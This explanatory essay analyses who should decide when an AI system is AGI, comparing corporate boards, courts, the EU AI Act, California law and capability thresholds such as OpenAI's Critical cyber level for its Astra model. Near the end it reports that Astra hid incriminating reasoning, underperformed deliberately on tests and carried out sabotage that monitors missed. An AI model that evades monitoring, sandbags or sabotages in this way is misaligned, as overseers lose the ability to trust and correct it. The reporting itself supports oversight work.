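Judges also have long experience of deciding whether directors acted honestly. In American company law, they usually let a decision stand if the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in the result. They examine the decision much more closely if a director stood to gain. If OpenAI's board had declared AGI, a judge could have read the directors' emails, asked whether they had seen the test results and checked whether any of them owned shares that would rise in value, all without deciding whether the system was AGI. But such a review would not have protected Microsoft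 if the directors had made an honest mistake after careful study.

Speed is a harder problem for courts. Almost 27 months passed between Musk's first complaint and the verdict, and by then OpenAI had replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5 and several later models. The case could have taken longer. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that Gonzalez Rogers thought the whole case was unlikely to be ready for trial until 2027 or 2028, although she offered an earlier trial on the question of greatest public interest.

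Courts can move faster when a deal depends on it. When Twitter sued Musk in July 2022 to make him complete his purchase of the company, the Delaware Court of Chancery scheduled a trial for October. But that dispute was mainly about the terms of one merger agreement. A judge deciding whether a model was AGI would also have had to hear evidence on how well it performed across a large part of the economy, and three months would hardly have been enough.

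A court also can't rule until someone with the right to sue brings a case. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk, a former donor and director, could not sue on the nonprofit's behalf. OpenAI pointed out that under California law, only a director, a minimum number of members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a nonprofit's director. The attorney general could have brought his own case but declined even to join Musk's. OpenAI and Microsoft were the obvious companies to sue over Microsoft's licence, since they had signed it, but neither had asked a court to find that GPT-4 was AGI.

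Musk's amended notice of April 2026 would have given the court a larger role, with continuing authority over OpenAI's product releases, fundraising and corporate deals. OpenAI objected that the judge would have to police business decisions "without endpoint or any workable limiting principle", and that she would displace the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI had an interest in less supervision, but its practical point is sound, because a judge with hundreds of other cases could not examine a new model every few months.

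The technical definition of AGI is a smaller obstacle to a court decision than it looks, because a court could treat it as American courts treat patents. In a patent trial, the judge decides what the disputed words of the patent mean, and the jury decides whether the product fits them. In an AGI trial, the judge could rule on whether "most economically valuable work" includes physical work, for example, and the jury could hear from economists and engineers before deciding whether the system met the definition as interpreted. The judge could also appoint her own expert.

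But the judge would be choosing much of the definition of AGI after the dispute had begun, and her ruling would bind only the parties to the case, and only on that contract and that model. If she ruled that GPT-4 was not AGI, it would take another lawsuit to decide whether GPT-5 was.

### The European Union's designation procedure

A government can set up a procedure in advance and start it without a lawsuit. The European Union did so in its AI Act of 2024, though for a label other than AGI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate a general-purpose model (one that performs a wide range of tasks) as having "systemic risk". The main test is whether the model's abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

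The procedure works as follows:

1. **Presumption.** The law presumes that a model meets the test if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is one calculation with decimal numbers. If a developer ran 10,000 chips that each did 400 trillion useful operations a second, it would cross the line in about 29 days.
2. **Notice.** The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the test or learning that it will. If it keeps quiet and the Commission finds out, the Commission can designate the model anyway.
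3. **Objection.** With its notice, the developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its abilities. It has to supply the evidence, and if the Commission is not persuaded, the model stays in the class.
4. **Alert.** A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model meets the test or poses a concrete risk across the EU. The panel has to give its reasons.
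5. **Decision.** The Commission can designate a model after an alert or on its own initiative, even if the developer used less computing power. It considers the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users, among other things.
6. **Review.** Six months after such a decision, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new and detailed reasons. It can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

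The developer of a designated model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must also publish a list of designated models.

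This procedure fills several of the gaps that Microsoft and OpenAI left in theirs. A developer cannot avoid scrutiny by saying nothing, because the Commission and the scientific panel can both start the process. The law specifies the deadline for notice, the criteria and the right to object. The scientists only advise, so an official whom the European Parliament can question is responsible for the result.

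Designation by the Commission works partly because the finding is much easier to make than a finding of AGI. The Commission compares a model with other models and doesn't have to determine whether it outperforms accountants or nurses. The developer also has less reason to keep contesting a designation, which creates extra work and may slow it down, whereas a declaration of AGI in 2023 would have taken away a licence worth billions.

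For the same reason, the procedure cannot settle whether anyone has built AGI. The test compares a new model with the leading ones, so a model that matches them will qualify whether they are mediocre or superhuman. The Commission's criteria include autonomy, but no level of it is decisive. If a company announced that it had built AGI, the Commission could treat the claim as evidence about the model, but the company would have the same duties as for any other model in the class.

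### Outside checks in California and the White House accord

American rules on frontier AI have focused on whether companies manage risk properly, and outside auditors are part of that approach. In 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year. A year later he signed a milder law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026.

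The California law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law as Newsom signed it did not require them to hire outside evaluators. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

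These duties apply whether or not anyone has found that a model is AGI. The state needs to know how much computing power and revenue a company has, and the company has to assess whether its model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Auditors are used to reading records and interviewing staff to check whether a company followed its published framework, but not to deciding whether a model outperforms people at most work.

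The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Despite the accord's title, none of these commitments depends on a finding that a company has built superintelligence or AGI.

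The accord could still matter, because a company that publicly hired an auditor and then ignored the findings would have to explain itself to customers and shareholders. But it lets each company choose its own auditor, and a company could withdraw just when its models became most powerful and the public had the most reason to want an audit.

### The argument from public authority

A system that outperformed people at most economically valuable work would affect the wages and safety of people who had never bought anything from OpenAI. These people cannot dismiss its directors and have no contract to sue under, but they can vote out a government. A government can also impose duties on a company without its consent. If a finding of AGI is going to change the rules for everyone, there is a good case that a public body should make it.

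OpenAI's own leaders have come close to saying this. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". They thought people around the world should decide democratically on the limits for AI, but admitted they did not yet know how to design such a process. They also proposed an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which would inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power and could restrict its use. Companies working below that level would need no licence.

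A month later, OpenAI said that its board would determine when it had attained AGI. The two positions are compatible if the board's finding settled only a licence question and the public set the rules for the technology, but OpenAI did not explain this division.

Altman (2026) went further in *Our principles*, writing in April 2026 that "key decisions about AI" should come from democratic processes and should not be "just made by AI labs". He also expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and international agencies to solve serious safety problems before continuing. The next day, OpenAI and Microsoft announced terms, negotiated in private, under which their payments no longer depended on AGI. Negotiating privately was reasonable because the terms concerned their own money. But as this case shows, Altman's principle commits OpenAI to little until somebody specifies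 which decisions are key.

These statements support public control over what companies may do with AGI. They give less support to a public decision on whether a particular model is AGI, because a vote cannot establish how well the model does a bookkeeper's job. Defining AGI, however, involves choices about whether physical work counts and how many false alarms to tolerate to avoid a late warning. Those choices depend on what people value and how much risk they will accept, so an elected legislature has a better claim to make them than a board, a panel or a judge. It could then leave the testing to specialists, much as the EU set its criteria by law and gave the scientists an advisory role.

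### Political pressure, expertise, secrecy and rivalry

Politicians would have their own reasons to want a particular answer. A government courting investment in data centres might resist a finding of AGI that would bring new restrictions, while one facing an election during a wave of job losses might want the finding quickly. Even routine statistics can come under political pressure. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counts American jobs, hours after it published weak figures.

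One protection is to let people whom politicians cannot dismiss make the finding. In the United States, a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private nonprofit, decides when a recession began, and the government generally accepts its dates. But the committee waits for reliable data, and it did not announce until 1 December 2008 that a recession had started in December 2007. A year's delay would be too long if AGI safeguards depended on the finding.

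The complaint that governments lack expertise has become weaker. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested leading models before their release, and the EU can call on its scientific panel. But governments still pay much less than AI companies, and they depend on those companies for access to unreleased models. The European Commission is in a stronger position than an agency that relies on the companies' goodwill, because it can demand documents and carry out its own evaluations. It still needs staff who know what to look for, or its right to evaluate models will be of little use.

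Secrecy is a harder problem, because governments have military uses for AI. A defence ministry that learned of a system far ahead of anything its rivals had might classify the finding and keep the system for itself. The public would then know less than it would have learned from a company's product launch. A law could require the agency to publish its decision and a summary of its reasons, but most such laws have exceptions for national security, which would likely cover AGI.

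Rivalry between countries would make any national finding less effective. If the United States found that an American company had reached AGI and required it to slow down, the finding would not bind a Chinese company, and American officials would know that when making the finding. This is the best argument for the international authority that OpenAI proposed in 2023.

The IAEA's record is a mixed precedent for a decision by governments. In September 2005, its 35-country board voted 22 to one, with 12 abstentions, that Iran had broken its agreement on nuclear inspections. Inspectors had established the facts, and governments then voted on whether those facts amounted to a breach. The vote was political, but the evidence was solid enough that only one country opposed the finding. North Korea shows the system's limits. It announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty that required the inspections,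 and it tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

Nuclear inspectors can also weigh uranium and plutonium, and they know roughly how many kilograms make a bomb. No comparable quantity marks the arrival of AGI. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested that an international agency could track computing power and energy use. Inspectors could use those figures to find out who was training the largest models, but they would still need to test the models' capabilities.

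## Triggers that need no declaration of AGI

A board, expert panel, court or government would have to establish that a particular system is AGI. A contract or policy can avoid this by tying its consequences to something else, such as a date, a sum of money, an amount of computing power or a specific ability. Microsoft and OpenAI have put dates, a payment cap and compute limits into their agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic also test their models for particular dangerous abilities and use the results to choose safeguards.

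### Dates and payment caps

Under the April 2026 terms, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft end after 2030, or sooner if they reach a reported $38 billion, and Microsoft's licence ends after 2032. To apply these terms, the companies need only the date and OpenAI's accounts. They could still disagree about how to count revenue, such as whether to include Amazon's cut of sales made through its cloud, but accountants routinely deal with such questions. If the cap covers payments from April 2026 at the old rate of 20 per cent, OpenAI will reach it before the end of 2030 as long as its revenue averages more than about $41 billion a year.

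Neither company can now gain much in its dealings with the other by exaggerating or playing down what a model can do. But setting a fixed date also means guessing when AGI will arrive. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft can keep selling it for about four years. If AGI takes until 2035, Microsoft's licence will end while OpenAI still has only the kind of technology it was always willing to sell.

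The nonprofit lost more from this change than either company did. According to OpenAI, its directors could once have kept a system from Microsoft by finding that it was AGI, but the April terms removed almost all of that power. The OpenAI Foundation can still replace the business's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release. The published terms leave unclear whether a halt at OpenAI would also stop Microsoft from using the same model under its own licence. The companies could fix this by excluding from the licence any model that the committee has halted, which would give the nonprofit a say over Microsoft's use of dangerous systems without having to decide whether they were AGI.

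### Compute limits

The October 2025 agreement set "compute thresholds" for any AGI that Microsoft tried to build with OpenAI's intellectual property. The two companies did not publish the thresholds or explain what would happen when a model reached one. Microsoft might have had to stop training, or it might only have had to ask permission.

The computing power used to train a model is easy to count. An engineer can multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. Another method is to multiply the number of parameters (the numbers a model learns) by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it reads, and then by six, because training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^25 operations. The two methods should roughly agree, so a company would struggle to hide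 a large training run from an auditor who saw both sets of records. Microsoft would presumably have counted the operations for its own models, and the companies did not mention any right for OpenAI to check the count.

The count of training operations is a much weaker guide to what the finished model can do, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If they halve the requirement every year, a limit set in 2026 would by 2029 allow a model that would have needed eight times the limit with 2026 methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reprints a similar point from a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, that efficiency gains appear to account for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. The count also omits the computing a model uses while it works on an answer, which can greatly improve the result.

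Microsoft may also have had a way around the limit. Its licence covered OpenAI's weights, so it could have taken a finished OpenAI model and trained it a little further. The companies did not publish whether OpenAI's own training of that model would count toward the limit. If it didn't, Microsoft could have produced a model as capable as anything OpenAI sold while staying far below the limit. If it did, Microsoft would have started with part of its allowance already used.

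Even these limits applied only until OpenAI declared AGI. The companies did not mention them in the list of terms they published in April 2026. If the limits survive, OpenAI could in theory keep them in force by never declaring AGI. The European Union uses compute more cautiously, since a large training run creates a presumption that the developer can contest.

### Astra and the Critical level

A test for a dangerous ability is closer to what people worry about than a date or a count of operations. OpenAI published its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025 to use two levels. As OpenAI describes them, a model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the company must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to such harm, and the company must have safeguards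 during development.

For cyberattack, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI reached a provisional conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, says that OpenAI "cannot rule out" the Critical level for the model. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. It had also paused some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, which involved a different model. It held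 back one large training run until 28 August.

"Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard for a precaution that causes a few weeks' delay, but it would have been an absurd standard for deciding whether Microsoft lost its licence.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the company now believed Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test that uses known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. OpenAI did not fully trust that result. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a case in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

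OpenAI's experts then tried Astra against harder targets. Astra built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system. An outside company, Irregular, also tested the model. All this is strong evidence of an unusual ability to attack software. But the first condition refers to "many" critical systems, and the evidence OpenAI described in its announcement came mainly from browser software and one operating system. Someone still had to judge that success there would carry over to other systems, which seems reasonable, particularly for a precaution.

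The designation led OpenAI to limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also added monitoring whenever the model operates tools, which can interrupt actions that appear unauthorised. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users may be able to review such an action, but a task running through OpenAI's developer interface will stop.

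### Who recommended, who decided and what the board did

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

OpenAI did not name anyone from these groups in its September announcement. It used "we" throughout, and the official who briefed reporters, Amelia Glaese, was a vice-president of research. Presumably the advisory group made a recommendation and the leadership accepted it, but the announcement does not record either step or whether anyone disagreed.

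The committee's part is even less clear. When OpenAI made the committee independent of management in 2024, it promised that company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major models. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, states that the committee has the final say over releases such as Astra's. This fits the framework if the leadership decides first and the committee then uses its power to halt a release. But there appears to be no public record that the committee reviewed the designation, asked for more tests or voted on the release. Kolter, its chair, had not commented publicly on OpenAI's recent safety incidents, according to the same article. Christiano joined only after Astra was released.

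The designation required OpenAI to decide whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but did not stop it from releasing Astra. OpenAI announced on the same day that the safeguards met this standard. That decision was arguably more important than the designation, and easier to dispute. In tests where attackers tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI has other defences behind the model, so this does not mean that one attempt in twelve would succeed in practice. The threshold's wording does not establish what refusal rate is good enough.

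OpenAI also writes the rules. Fortune (2025) reports that the April 2025 revision allowed for the possible release of a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas OpenAI had earlier promised to release nothing above "medium risk". In August 2026, two weeks before it designated Astra, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Safety rules need updating as models change, but no outsider can veto OpenAI's changes to its definition of Critical, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI each needed the other's consent to change the definition of AGI in their contract.

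The company's conduct over Astra counts in its favour. It announced the possible danger before anyone forced it to, delayed parts of a valuable product and restricted what customers could do with it. Calling a product too dangerous to sell without limits can also be effective advertising, but a company that cared only about sales would probably have preferred to find that Astra fell just short of the threshold.

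### Pass marks and staff surveys

OpenAI's biological tests show how much a result can depend on the pass mark. One measures how well a model predicts whether altered versions of a harmless virus will assemble properly, a skill that could in principle help with more dangerous work. OpenAI set a provisional mark of 0.600, and Astra scored 0.528. With a mark of 0.500, both Astra and Sol would have passed. For three newer tests of Critical biological ability, OpenAI chose the marks after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. It admitted that setting them was difficult and expected to change them. Astra missed all of these marks, most by a wide margin, and no single score would have been decisive. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the marks so that Astra would miss them, but an outside body that chose them in advance could offer better assurance than the developer can.

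Anthropic also judges its own models. It has thresholds called CB-1 and CB-2 for help with chemical and biological weapons, and another for a sustained doubling of the speed of research. The weapons thresholds resemble OpenAI's in that testers can give a model relevant tasks and ask experts how much it really helps.

The research threshold is harder to apply because somebody has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. A laboratory that makes a year's progress in six months has doubled its speed, but some of the gain may have come from buying twice as many chips and hiring a hundred researchers. One way to make the estimate is to ask the staff, but they may not know, and METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey. The company makes this estimate about itself, so the numerical threshold is less objective than it looks next to "most economically valuable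 work".

These thresholds are narrower than AGI, so it is easier to agree on whether a model has met them. Two experts who disagree about whether nursing counts as economically valuable work can still agree that a model has broken into a browser. But the company still decides whether a threshold has been met, and it also runs the tests and releases the product.

### Perplexity as a common measure

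OpenAI wants the industry to agree on shared steps. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, proposed common limits in an essay on 22 November 2026. Altman and Brockman followed on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Both proposals rely on perplexity.

A language model reads a text and gives every possible next token a probability. To score the model, researchers take the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

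log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

and perplexity is e raised to that number. A model that has narrowed each next token to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10, as Head Topics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) explains, and a model that predicted everything with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. Lower is better.

OpenAI published scores measuring how well its models predict company code that it kept out of their training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The descriptions in the table come from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column converts the scores, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

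| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | New abilities that OpenAI cannot predict |

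The end of the AGI clause removed one reason for keeping such figures private, though nobody has shown that it led OpenAI to publish them.

Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki himself listed the measure's weaknesses. Laboratories use different test data, perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Step-by-step reasoning also makes models far more capable without improving their scores. The blogger thezvi points out that OpenAI's scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 hardly differ, although almost three years separate the models. A limit based only on perplexity would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

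Comparing laboratories may be easier than critics fear. Microsoft tested its own base model on the same data as OpenAI and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. But Microsoft's AI chief cautioned that laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A single test would also be easy to cheat. A developer who knew the test used computer code could train a model mainly on biology, get a poor score and stay within the limit.

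### The proposal of 30 November 2026

Altman and Brockman propose two principles. The first would limit how smart superintelligence becomes "relative to people", though the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They argue that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold.

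Perplexity fits the second principle better than the first. It could mark out a series of steps, but it measures how well a model predicts a text, so we couldn't tell from a log-perplexity of 0.70 how far the model exceeds a scientist or an engineer. To apply the first principle, someone would have to measure that gap in another way, and would run into many of the problems with the Charter's phrase "outperform humans".

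The condition for passing the first threshold concerns monitorability, roughly whether people can still tell what a model is doing and why. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage that OpenAI's internal monitors missed.

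OpenAI had reasons for releasing Astra anyway. Most of the worrying results came from tests in which people had told the model to misbehave, and in other tests it broke fewer safety rules than Sol. But a standard that allows a release after monitorability has fallen needs to set a minimum level of monitorability, and Altman and Brockman did not propose one. They conceded that interpreting shared standards would "inevitably require some degree of judgment".

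They also did not name anyone to make that judgement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Pachocki's essay had similar gaps, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Each developer would by default measure its own model, since outsiders cannot run the test on an unreleased system without the developer's help. In 2023, Altman and Brockman did suggest an international agency to inspect the most powerful systems when they proposed limits on them.

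Embedded evaluators could do the measuring, using test data that the developers had never seen, but someone would still need to choose the limit and act on a breach. Altman and Brockman write that "society must answer" how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, which suggests a public decision, but they describe no procedure for making it. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Amodei called for legislation requiring risk assessments and independent testing on the day they published. A law could establish who decides. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called OpenAI's proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, so it may be unfair to expect a finished procedure, though the whole idea depends on details such as who measures.

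### The case for one public declaration

Unlike these triggers, a declaration of AGI would get people's attention. Few voters could explain what changes when a model goes from High to Critical, or how OpenAI's Critical compares with Anthropic's CB-2. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) warns that people cannot prepare for progress they do not appreciate, and that tests of biological risk and automated research are hard to grasp. "We have built a machine that does most jobs better than people" is much easier to understand, and a government that ignored such an announcement would have to explain why.

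One general finding could also cover dangers that nobody has written a threshold for. OpenAI does not know which abilities will appear when its models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.70, and Pachocki admitted that it may not be testing for them. A model could stay below every published threshold for cyberattack and biological weapons and still change the economy within a few years, with no warning to people who watched only those thresholds.

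A declaration would work as a warning only if the public trusted whoever made it. Huang announced AGI twice in 2026, and Brockman's statement in September led to a week of argument but no new obligations. A declaration would be harder to dismiss if it came from a body that had no product to sell and was required to publish its reasons.

Timing is a bigger difficulty. Astra reached the Critical level for cyberattack at a time when a careful board applying the Charter would probably not have called it AGI. Anyone who waited for a declaration of AGI before adding safeguards would have released Astra without them.
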